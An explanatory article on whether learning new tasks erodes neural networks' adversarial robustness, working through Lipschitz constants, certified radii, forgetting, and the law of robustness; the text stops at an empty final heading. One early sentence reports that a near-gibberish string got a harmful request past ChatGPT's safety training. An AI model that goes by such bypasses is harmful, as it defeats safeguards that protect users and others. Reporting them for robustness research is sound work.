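# Does learning new capabilities reduce adversarial robustness in neural networks?

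## Lipschitz constants, margins and certified radii

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class it can recognise. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep that answer correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to the picture, and ordinary networks have very little of it.

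Networks can keep learning after their initial training, as when a classifier gains new classes, a robot new tasks or a language model new skills. Such learning may make a network easier to fool. One explanation is that a network that fits more tasks needs an output that changes faster as its input changes. The Lipschitz constant measures the fastest such change. When it grows, the region around each input where the answer provably stays the same shrinks, and attacks become easier. This argument has gaps, most of which are visible once its terms are defined exactly, but it is attractive because every step has a formula or a measurement.

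### Adversarial examples, attacks and proofs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In the classic case, adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon, although a person still sees a panda. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) also gives examples from outside vision. In one, people hear "What is the time?" in a recording that a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". In another, a string of near-gibberish gets a harmful request past ChatGPT's safety training.

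There are two common measures of how much an image has changed. Both are norms of δ, the list of changes with one number per pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The two norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation, so a robustness figure means very little unless the norm is stated. For example, a 28 × 28 image has 784 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in both norms. Changing every pixel by 0.036, which is hard to see, gives 0.036 in ℓ∞ but about 1.0 in ℓ2.

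One way to measure robustness is to attack the network and report its robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it still answers correctly under a named attack of a stated size. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. The usual baseline attack is PGD (projected gradient descent). It repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the allowed distance. AutoAttack runs four attacks, two of them variants of PGD, and is usually the stronger test. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial examples made with these attacks so that it learns to resist them.

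A failed attack proves little, because a better one may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, as Mangal and colleagues point out. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) recall in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many defences accepted at one leading conference that year proved inadequate soon after the organisers announced the acceptances.

Robustness can also be proved rather than tested with attacks. A certified radius is a distance within which provably no change to the input can alter the network's answer. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network answers correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Most practical certifiers are sound but incomplete: they never certify an input whose answer an attack could change, but they also fail to certify many inputs that are robust. Complete certifiers, which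 always determine whether an input is robust, have to solve an NP-complete problem and struggle with networks of modern size. True robust accuracy lies between verified accuracy and the robust accuracy measured with attacks, and for an ordinary network the gap between those two can be enormous.

Robustness proofs fall into several families. *SHIELD* (2025) applies one of them, interval bound propagation, to a sequence of tasks. The explanation tested here relies on another, which starts from the Lipschitz constant.

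### From the Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Write F(x) for the vector of scores that a network returns at input x. Its Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖F(u) − F(v)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. In words, L is the largest ratio between the change in output and the change in input. If L = 5, then moving the input by 0.1 moves the score vector by at most 0.5. For a smooth function with a single output, L is simply the steepest slope anywhere.

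The other quantity is the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The answer is correct when m is positive, so an attacker has to reduce m to zero to change it.

How far must the input move for that? Pick the correct class and any one rival, and change the input by δ. The score vector then moves by at most L‖δ‖₂. The attacker does best when the correct score falls by some amount a, the rival's score rises by the same a, and nothing else moves. The length of that movement is √(a² + a²) = √2·a, so a can be at most L‖δ‖₂/√2. The gap between the two scores closes by 2a, which is at most √2·L·‖δ‖₂. In other words, if the whole score vector has Lipschitz constant L, the difference of two scores has constant at most √2·L. Every rival starts at least m behind, so none can catch up as long as √2·L·‖δ‖₂ stays below m. The certified radius is therefore

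r = m / (√2 · L).

The factor is √2 because the ℓ2 norm limits the combined movement of the two scores. In the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can move by the full amount at once, so the factor becomes 2. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the general version, in which the factor for the ℓp norm is 2 to the power 1 − 1/p.

For example, with a margin of m = 2 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 5, the certified radius is 2/(1.414 × 5) = 0.283. If L doubles to 10 and the margin stays at 2, the radius halves to 0.141, which is the case the explanation describes. But if the margin also doubles, to 4, the radius stays at 0.283.

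Doubling every score of a network produces that last case. L doubles, but the highest score on every input is still the highest, so the network gives the same answers as before and the same attacks fool it. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, treats a common training setting, the temperature τ, as the same kind of rescaling, since dividing the scores by τ multiplies L by 1/τ. Ordinary training also tends to inflate scores, because the usual loss keeps falling as the correct class pulls further ahead. Growth in L alone is therefore not evidence about robustness, which has to be judged by the ratio of margin to L.

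A large margin is evidence of robustness only if L is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a built-in limit on L, explains that an ordinary network may have a large margin at an input and lose it within a tiny distance. A network trained with a limit on L but without attention to its margins may have valid certified radii that are close to zero.

Earlier work had related Lipschitz constants to adversarial examples, and Tsuzuku and colleagues turned the radius formula into a working training method. Their Lipschitz-margin training sets a target radius c and adds √2·c·L to the score of every incorrect class during training. The network then classifies a training example correctly only if the right class leads by more than √2·c·L, which is the condition for a certified radius of c. Since the added amount grows with L, the network gains nothing by scaling up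 all its scores. If c is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

At moderate settings, this training reduced clean accuracy only slightly. On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network trained this way had 96.38% clean accuracy, compared with 98.31% for one trained with ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Under an attack of ℓ2 size 0.5, their accuracies were 55.11% and 20.98%, respectively. These last two figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them, but the gap is large.

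### What people actually compute

In practice, L is almost never known exactly, because computing it is NP-hard. Researchers instead compute a Lipschitz bound, a number that L cannot exceed. They usually build this bound layer by layer.

A plain feed-forward network alternates two operations. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights (and adds a constant, which has no effect on distances), then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero and never increases the distance between two inputs. A matrix stretches different directions by different amounts, and its largest singular value is the greatest stretch it applies to any of them. So two inputs at distance d are at most σ₁d apart after the first layer, at most σ₂σ₁d apart after the second, and so on, where σₖ is the largest singular value of the k-th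 weight matrix. For a network of D layers,

L ≤ σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σ_D.

The product of the layers' largest singular values is easy to compute, but as a bound on the Lipschitz constant it is, in the words of Luo and colleagues, "typically loose", because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the one the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might stretch three directions by 3, 1 and 2, and the next might stretch the same directions by 1, 3 and 2, with no nonlinearity between them. Each matrix has largest singular value 3, so the product bound is 9. The combined stretches are 3, 3 and 4, so the true constant is 4. Raising both 3s by 10% raises the bound by 21%, to 10.89, but the combined stretches become 3.3, 3.3 and 4, so the true constant is still 4.

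Depth makes this much worse. If the largest singular value grows by 10% in each of ten layers, the bound on the Lipschitz constant grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. With the margin unchanged, a certified radius of 0.283 then falls to 0.109, even though the true constant may hardly change. If a reported doubling of the Lipschitz constant after a new task was calculated as a product over layers, it may therefore reflect a looser bound rather than a less robust network.

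The bound can also rise without any new task. Luo's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models how the product bound changes during ordinary training. In this model, the randomness of training on small batches of data contributes a term that is never negative, so Luo predicts that the bound keeps rising slowly even when training has nearly converged. A network that has learned a second task should therefore be compared with one trained only on the first task for the same total number of steps, because longer training alone may explain an increase in the bound.

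A certificate can instead use a local Lipschitz constant, which covers only a neighbourhood of one input, whereas the global constant covers all pairs of inputs, including ones that resemble no real picture. The local constant is never larger than the global one, and it gives a valid certificate as long as the radius stays inside the neighbourhood. The distinction matters for continual learning. If a new task makes the network steep around the new task's images and leaves it unchanged everywhere else, the global constant grows, and the certified radius it gives shrinks for every old image too, even though the local constants at the old images and the attacks that work on them are the same as before.

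Exact local Lipschitz constants are available only for small networks. For larger ones, researchers often sample gradients near an input and take the largest norm. This gives a lower bound on the true local constant, so it can't certify a radius. The product bound is an upper bound on the global constant, so the values two papers report as "L" can err in opposite directions.

Lipschitz constants are also harder to use with transformers, the architecture behind language models and many robot models. Luo and colleagues note that standard dot-product attention, which relates different parts of the input to each other, has no finite global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Only local bounds exist. Distance is also harder to define for text, since one cannot change a word by 0.01.

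### How loose the certificate is

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how far a Lipschitz certificate underestimates the smallest perturbation that fools a network, and found that most of the underestimate came from computing the Lipschitz bound layer by layer. Dividing the margin by the computed bound, by the global constant and by the local constant gives three successively larger distances, all of which should be smaller than that perturbation. On a small network for 28 × 28 images with ordinary training, replacing the computed bound with an estimate of the global constant increased the distance by a factor of 39.9. Using the local constant increased it by a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times that distance. The global and local constants were estimated from sampled gradients, so the split between the factors is approximate.

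In the ordinary network, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation the attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. Lipschitz-margin training closed most of this gap. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation that broke the ordinary network. In an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the last factor was above 2.4, higher than in the ordinary network, so even a radius based on a good estimate of the local constant understated how large a perturbation the attack needed.

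How much a change in the certified radius shows about robustness depends on how the network was trained. The radius tracks actual robustness fairly closely if training took the bound into account, but in an ordinary network it is small and only loosely related to actual robustness.

### The four links

The explanation that learning new tasks erodes robustness by way of the Lipschitz constant is really four claims:

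1. The Lipschitz constant grows as the network learns more tasks.
2. The margin on earlier inputs does not grow in proportion.
3. The certified radius on those inputs shrinks.
4. Attacks on those inputs succeed more often.

If L grows and the margin grows proportionally less, the certified radius shrinks. It is less safe to infer from a smaller radius that L has grown, because a radius computed from a product bound can shrink even when the true constant has not grown. A smaller certified radius also doesn't imply that more attacks will succeed. The radius is a lower bound on the distance an attacker must cover, and that distance can stay the same when the bound falls. In the ordinary network above, the median certified radius could halve from 0.012 to 0.006 while the attack still needed a distance of 0.97.

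Conversely, the distance that an attack needs could drop from 0.97 to 0.5 while the certificate stays at 0.012, because the certificate is far below both distances. Higher attack success after a network learns a new task is therefore real evidence of lost robustness, but by itself it is weak evidence that the Lipschitz constant caused the loss. To support the whole explanation, an experiment would have to measure L, margins and attack success on the same network before and after it learns the task, and account for forgetting.

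### Learning in stages, and forgetting

Continual learning means learning tasks one after another, with little or no access to data from earlier ones. When a neural network trains on a new task, its weights change to fit the new data, and its clean accuracy on earlier tasks drops, often steeply. Researchers call this loss forgetting. A common measure is backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the network learned each one and the end of training. If two earlier tasks start at 90% and 80% and end at 70% and 76%, backward transfer is −12 points. The simplest remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of earlier examples that the trainer mixes into later training.

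How severe forgetting appears depends on the test. In the task-incremental setting, the model is told which task an input belongs to. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all the classes seen so far. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits that arrive two at a time, where the network picks either between two digits, such as zero and one, or among all ten. The class-incremental setting can also reduce margins. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest rival score, and every new class adds a potential rival, so even if all the old scores stay the same, the margin on an old image can only stay the same or fall.

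van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, ran both tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes. The figures are final clean accuracy, averaged over all ten tasks.

| Training | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no remedy | 61.43% | 7.71% |
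| With a replay buffer of 100 images per class | 76.43% | 37.57% |
| All tasks at once | 78.78% | 49.78% |

The 7.71% is less than a network would score by getting the last ten classes perfectly right and everything else wrong.

A network must classify an input correctly to classify it robustly, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In the worst cell of that table, robust accuracy is therefore at most 7.71% under any attack. Someone comparing robust accuracy before and after the ten tasks could easily attribute the collapse to a growing Lipschitz constant, but it would have happened even if L had never changed. In the radius formula, a forgotten input has a negative margin, so no value of L gives it a certified radius.

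One correction is to divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy, or equivalently to attack only the inputs that the network still gets right. This helps, but it introduces a bias, because the inputs that the network hasn't forgotten probably had large margins to begin with and would have been harder to attack anyway. It is better to compare the same inputs before and after the new training, keeping only those that the network gets right both times.

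Even that does not completely separate forgetting from fragility, because margins shrink before they turn negative. If an old image's margin drops from 2 to 0.2 while L stays at 5, its certified radius falls from 0.283 to 0.028. The network still classifies the image correctly, so clean accuracy does not reflect any forgetting.

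## What mathematics says about fitting more tasks

One mathematical version of the claim that L grows as a network learns more tasks is easy to prove. Let L* be the smallest Lipschitz constant among all functions that exactly fit the examples seen so far. A new task adds examples, and any function that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one, so L* either stays the same or rises.

L* describes the best possible function, and a trained network may be far from it. Computing L* is still useful because it shows when a new task makes some loss of robustness unavoidable.

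### The smallest constant that fits every example

For a function that returns a single number, L* has a simple formula. If the inputs are xᵢ and the labels yᵢ, then

L* = the largest value of |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs of examples.

No function can do better, because its output has to change by |yᵢ − yⱼ| on the way from xᵢ to xⱼ. A construction that McShane published in 1934 shows that this value is also enough:

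f(z) = the smallest value of yᵢ + L*·‖z − xᵢ‖ over all examples i.

The function f can be built from cones, one standing on its tip at each example, with the tip at the height of the label and sides of slope L*. At every input, f takes the height of the lowest cone, so it is never steeper than L*. At xⱼ the example's own cone has height yⱼ, and every other cone is at least that high because L* is at least the slope between any two examples, so f fits every label. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction to extend a function beyond its original inputs without making it steeper.

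For instance, the examples could be points on a line, with the sign of f as the classifier's answer. If the labels are −1 and +1, an attacker has to move the score f by 1 to reach zero, so the certified radius at each example is 1/L*.

| Examples | L* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → −1 and 1 → +1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus 1.25 → −1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| The same two, plus 3 → −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

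The example at 1.25 quadruples L* because its label differs by 2 from that of a point only 0.25 away. The label of the example at 3 also differs by 2 from its neighbour's, but the two points are 2 apart, so the example needs a slope of only 1 and leaves L* unchanged.

With the example at 1.25, some of the loss is unavoidable for any classifier, whether or not it has a Lipschitz constant. A classifier that gets both 1 and 1.25 right must change its answer somewhere between them. The distances from that place to the two points add up to 0.25, so at least one of the points is within 0.125 of a wrong answer. If the old boundary was halfway between 0 and 1, the robust distance of the old example at 1 falls from 0.5 to less than 0.25, wherever the new boundary goes.

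The certified radius at 0 also falls from 0.5 to 0.125, but only because the calculation uses a global Lipschitz constant. A function can rise from −1 at 0 to +1 at 1 exactly as before, then drop steeply to −1 at 1.25. The nearest misclassified input to 0 is then still 0.5 away.

The increase in L* also depends on holding the labels at −1 and +1. A classifier needs only the right sign, so it could output −0.25, +0.25 and −0.25 at the three points and keep L = 2. The margin would then be a quarter of what it was, and the certified radius would still be 0.125. The new example therefore forces down the ratio of margin to L, even if L stays the same.

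Giving the model a task label can remove the conflict. Suppose the label is an extra input, 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one. The points at 1 and 1.25 are then √(0.25² + 1²) ≈ 1.03 apart, so this pair needs a slope of only 1.94, and L* stays at 2. An attacker who can't change the label can no longer get from one point to the other. So a pair of tasks that forces a loss of robustness in the class-incremental setting may not force one in the task-incremental setting. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) suggests a related remedy for very large datasets, which is to pad the inputs with extra coordinates that spread the examples out.

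The formula extends to several classes if the target is a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Any two targets for different classes are √2 apart in ℓ2 norm, and Kirszbraun's 1934 theorem gives the same pairwise rule for vectors of scores. If D is the distance between the closest two examples from different classes, then L* = √2/D. The margin is 1, so the radius formula m/(√2·L) gives D/2. No classifier can achieve a larger radius for both members of that closest pair. The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula for L*, so a new class raises L* only if one of its examples is closer than D to an example from another class.

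### How close real classes are

For real tasks, then, a lot depends on D. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured it in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images from different classes are about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ norm, while the usual attack size is 0.031. A classifier could therefore correctly label every point within about 0.1 of each training image, a radius more than three times the attack size. On all four image datasets they measured, D was more than twice the usual attack size.

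The CIFAR-10 figure already covers all ten classes. If a network learns the classes in sequence, as five tasks of two classes each, D can shrink along the way, but it ends at 0.21. At the usual attack size, none of these tasks forces a loss of robustness on the training images, so any loss there has another cause.

This argument shows that a suitable function exists, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues construct a function much like the cones above. It computes the distance from an input to each class, which works badly on new photographs when distance is measured between raw pixels. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from the training methods, which either fail to make the network smooth around the data or make it smooth in a way that generalises poorly.

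Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data the trade-off is unavoidable. In their model, every example has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that matches the label, say, 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each consisting of random noise with its mean shifted slightly towards the label, by an amount η. One weak feature is nearly useless, but if η = 3/√d, the average of all d has the right sign more than 99% of the time. The most accurate classifiers therefore rely on the weak features.

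Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 2η. The attacker can then shift the mean of every weak feature from +η to −η, which is its mean in the other class. This makes an attacked example whose strong feature is right indistinguishable from an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier must misclassify one of them. These unaltered examples are 5% of the data, and the attacked ones come from the other 95%, so each point of clean accuracy gained on the 5% can lower accuracy under attack by up to 19 points. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, while one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

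The separation that Yang and colleagues measured is good evidence that real images are unlike the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but it doesn't quite establish this. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the attack size 2η in that model is about 0.11. If someone drew 50,000 examples from it, the closest two from different classes would almost certainly be more than 3 apart in ℓ∞ norm, because the weak features are so noisy. The sample would look extremely well separated, yet the trade-off would still hold. Separation in a sample guarantees that robust answers are possible on that sample, but it is weaker evidence about new inputs.

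People classify ordinary photographs accurately, and the usual attacks don't confuse them. This is the stronger reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable for such images, but it weakens as tasks become finer. A network can probably tell dogs from cars both accurately and robustly, but a later task of separating two similar breeds might depend on many faint cues like those in the mathematical model.

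### The law of robustness

So far the function could be as complicated as it liked. A real network has a fixed number of parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this matters. Their result, the law of robustness, concerns a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples with d-dimensional inputs. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

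ε · √(nd/p),

where ε measures how much of the noise the network has fitted. Merely fitting n numbers takes roughly n parameters. To fit them with an L that doesn't grow with n or d, a network needs about nd.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution, with labels between −1 and +1.
- The labels contain real noise. Some part of each label, with average square σ² > 0, is unpredictable from the input.
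- The network fits some of that noise, so its mean squared error on the training examples is at most σ² − ε.
- A small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the output, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do.

A data distribution satisfies isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant of the distribution. The typical deviation is therefore at most about L·√(c/d), so smooth functions are almost constant on the data when d is large. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy isoperimetry.

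The proof starts with a single function, fixed before the data are drawn. Its training error can fall below σ² − ε only if its outputs correlate with the label noise by about ε/2 on average. Because the function was chosen independently of the noise, each example contributes a random positive or negative term to this average, and isoperimetry limits the term's size to about L/√d. The probability that n such terms average ε/2 or more is roughly exp(−ndε²/L²), leaving out constants.

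Training selects the network's function based on the data. But nearby parameter values give nearly the same function, so there are only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions to select from, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits the noise is at most exp(p − ndε²/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about ndε²/p, which is the law of robustness.

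For continual learning, the useful part of the bound is the ratio n/p. Suppose CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks of 5,000 training images each, and the network has a million parameters. Then √(nd/p) is √(5,000 × 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3.9 after one task and 12.4 after all ten, an increase by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.16. If the network instead gains a million parameters with each task, n/p is constant and the bound stays at 3.9. The order of the tasks does not matter, because the law applies to any function that fits the pooled data, however it was trained. The factor of 3.16 also does not depend on d, which helps because the relevant dimension for photographs may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

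These numbers show how the bound scales and aren't actual Lipschitz constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. For 50,000 Gaussian inputs with 3,072 dimensions and a million parameters, the guaranteed minimum for L is about 0.012, even with every other quantity at its most favourable value. Any network that usefully separates two classes already has a larger L. The law therefore shows that the lower bound on L rises with n/p, but it can't show that a particular network is fragile.

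Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a small L either. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. One kind achieves the small L that the law allows once p reaches about nd. The other, which keeps its first layer random and trains only the last, isn't robust at any size.

### Other assumptions about the data

Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and required only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Smooth functions are then less tightly concentrated, and the factor d disappears from the exponent in the proof. The bound becomes ε·√(n/p), which doesn't rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters. They point out that researchers have fitted CIFAR-10 robustly with about a million parameters, far fewer than nd ≈ 154 million. The result for the ten tasks is the same, because √(n/p)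 also grows by a factor of 3.16 at fixed p.

They also proved a bound of order ε·n^(1/d) that applies to every function, no matter how many parameters it has. It holds because, as more examples are added to a bounded region, some must eventually lie close together, and noisy labels then differ over short distances, as with the points at 1 and 1.25. But in high dimensions this crowding increases extremely slowly. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.0035, and ten times as many images would raise it by less than 0.1%. If the images lay on a roughly 20-dimensional surface and the exponent became 1/20, ten times as many would raise it by 12%.

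Peter keeps the factor d under a weaker assumption, that the outputs of smooth functions have exponential tails rather than the thinner Gaussian ones. Inputs whose coordinates follow independent Laplace distributions, for example, meet this assumption but not the original one. The result requires the network to be small enough that Q, which is roughly p times a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. Many modern networks are larger than that relative to their data, and for them the floor is proportional to n/(n + Q) instead. This floor starts lower but can rise faster. If Q is 1,000 times n after the first task, ten equal tasks raise the floor by a factor of 9.9.

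Peter also mentions two results that bear on the other conditions. In July 2026, Shmalo proved the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for Gaussian data and two-layer networks with weights of any size. A companion paper by Peter gives a bound for mixtures that depends on the average of the groups' isoperimetric constants rather than the worst one, so a single task with a poor constant weakens the bound less.

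### A law for classifiers

All of these bounds concern L for a function fitted to numerical labels, but rescaling a classifier's scores can change its L by any amount. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this distance.

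If a classifier gets more training labels right than the best achievable error rate would allow, its class stability is provably at most of order (1/ε)·√(p/(nd)), or of order 1/√d if that is larger. (Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers available, which stands in for the parameter count and must be at least n.) The first expression is the reciprocal of the bound in the law of robustness. With p fixed, training on ten equal tasks instead of one lowers it by a factor of 3.16, but the limit on stability stops falling once it reaches order 1/√d. A similar theorem covers the average margin divided by L, which sets the certified radius. This is much closer to what the explanation needs, because it means that more data at a fixed model size limits the robust distance itself.

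In their experiments, they trained fully connected networks of different sizes, with four or eight hidden layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 until each network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly. They then attacked the test images with several ℓ2 attacks of increasing size and recorded the smallest change that succeeded. On CIFAR-10, both the average distance and the ratio of margin to L increased with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, showed the same trend in average distance.

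This agrees with the theory's direction, but it isn't a close test. The widest of the eight-layer networks has roughly 36 million parameters, well short of nd ≈ 154 million, so the levelling-off came before the theory's threshold. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only around 50%. The distances are also approximate, since an attack can miss the nearest wrong answer, and where every attack failed the experimenters recorded the largest size they had tried. Most importantly for continual learning, the experiments varied p but not n, so they didn't test what happens when a network of fixed size is given more to learn.

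In a further experiment, von Berg and colleagues increased the variance of synthetic Gaussian data, which weakens isoperimetry. With low variance, stability rose with width and levelled off as before, but with high variance it became erratic and fell for the widest networks. Extra parameters may therefore not improve stability when the data are not concentrated enough. However, this was a toy problem with a linear boundary.

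More and colleagues ask whether low error under attack on the training examples carries over to new ones. They start by bounding the training error under attack. If the mean squared error on clean training examples is R, the network's Lipschitz constant is L, and an attacker can move inputs by up to ρ, this error is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new examples, the error can't be lower than the noise variance σ². Suppose σ² = 0.25 and the network has fitted enough noise to bring R down to 0.09. With L = 10 and ρ = 0.01, its training error under attack is at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16, while its error on new examples is at least 0.25. A smooth network that has memorised noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

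The paper uses this to derive two lower bounds on L. The bound for all smooth functions together is n^(1/d) again. The bound for only those functions with a small error under attack also depends on ρ. The paper is entirely theoretical, and this second bound is vacuous for ordinary images. It requires ε to exceed a multiple of n^(−1/d), but n^(−1/d) is 0.996 for CIFAR-10 and ε can't be larger than 1. The second bound also doesn't contain p, so it doesn't help explain what happens when a network of fixed size keeps learning.

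### How a continual learner can avoid the bound

L* and the law both describe a function that fits all the data at once, but a network that learns tasks in sequence may forget earlier examples. In the line example, a network that learns 1.25 → −1 and forgets 1 → +1 can output −1 everywhere. It then gets the forgotten example wrong but fits the other two with L = 0, because it no longer meets the constraint that would have raised L.

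The n in the law should therefore be the number of examples that the network still fits. If it fits only the latest task, the bound after ten tasks is the same as after one. With a replay buffer, the bound rises, but by less than if the network still fit all ten tasks. For example, if the buffer stores 100 images for each class of CIFAR-100, the network at the tenth task has 9,000 old images and 5,000 new ones. If it fits the noise in only those images, the bound rises by a factor of √(14,000/5,000) ≈ 1.67, compared with 3.16 if it still fit all ten tasks. One way to test this explanation is to check whether, other things being equal, L grows most in the networks that best retain earlier tasks.

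A continual learner may also not fit the noise. The law applies only when training error is below the noise level, and a network that sees each example once or twice, or stops training early, may never reach that level. Without noise there is no general bound of this kind, because a single smooth function could generate all the labels, so the same L could fit any number of examples. Real datasets do contain some noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. The law does not apply to a network that learns the other 96.7% and ignores the errors.

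Finally, a network's L may be far above the minimum, because ordinary training doesn't select for the smoothest function that fits. If the minimum rises from 3.9 to 12.4 while the network's actual L is 200, the new tasks haven't forced L to change. L can also grow for reasons unrelated to the number of tasks. For example, Luo's model predicts that L rises slowly with longer training.

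## Measured growth of the Lipschitz constant during continual learning

The mathematics doesn't settle whether L grows as a trained network learns more tasks. Much of the evidence comes from research on loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks after learning many others. Researchers looking for the cause have tracked networks' weights over tens or hundreds of tasks. The weights tend to keep growing unless the training method limits them, but L doesn't always grow with them.

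### Weights over long task sequences

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to several thousand tasks. In one sequence, each task was to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs, using 1,200 training images. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except for the output layer, which was new for each task. Their earlier paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), had reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear classifier achieves. Forgetting can't explain this fall, because the network was always tested on the task it had just learned.

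Dohare and colleagues tracked weights on permuted MNIST, a problem that needs less computation. Each task shuffles the pixels of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits in a new way, using the same shuffle for every image. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units saw each image once per task, for 800 tasks. The average absolute weight rose steadily at every step size they plotted. They also tried five existing methods that might preserve plasticity, and only two stopped the growth: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and Shrink and Perturb, which also adds random noise to them.

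The product bound on L depends on each layer's largest singular value, and the average absolute weight is only a rough guide to that. In an n × n matrix, the squared weights and the squared singular values have the same sum, so the largest singular value is at least √n times the average absolute weight, or 44.7 times for n = 2,000. With a standard random initialisation, the average absolute weight in such a layer is about 0.025. This implies a largest singular value of at least 1.1, but the actual value is about 2.8. The average absolute weight could therefore double without the largest singular value rising, because the smaller singular values could increase instead. Steady growth in the average over hundreds of tasks makes a rise in the largest singular value likely, but doesn't show how large that rise is.

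In *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) measured singular values directly in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, as it learned to memorise random labels for images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They replaced the labels with new random ones after every 20 passes through the data. Over 30 such tasks, the largest singular value, averaged over the layers, rose in networks trained without regularisation, while their ability to fit new labels declined. This is fairly direct evidence that the factors in the product bound grow over a sequence of tasks.

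In an appendix, they conclude that the Lipschitz constant of the whole network must be rising too. This doesn't follow, because the product of the layers' constants is only an upper bound on the network's constant. ResNet-18 also contains batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard spread. If every weight in the layer before it doubles, that layer's largest singular value doubles, but the normalisation cancels the change, so the network computes the same function and its Lipschitz constant stays the same.

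The appendix also uses L to argue that gradient descent stops converging when L is too large for the step size. The constant in that theorem limits how fast the gradient changes with the *weights*, not how fast the output changes with the input, so convergence problems would not be evidence of adversarial fragility.

The basic permuted-MNIST network has no normalisation, so larger weights can raise L, but they can also raise the margins by the same factor. The network has four weight matrices, so doubling every weight would multiply both L and every margin by 16 (ignoring biases). None of these experiments included an adversarial attack or measured margins, so they can't distinguish this harmless growth from a real loss of robustness.

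### New tasks or longer training

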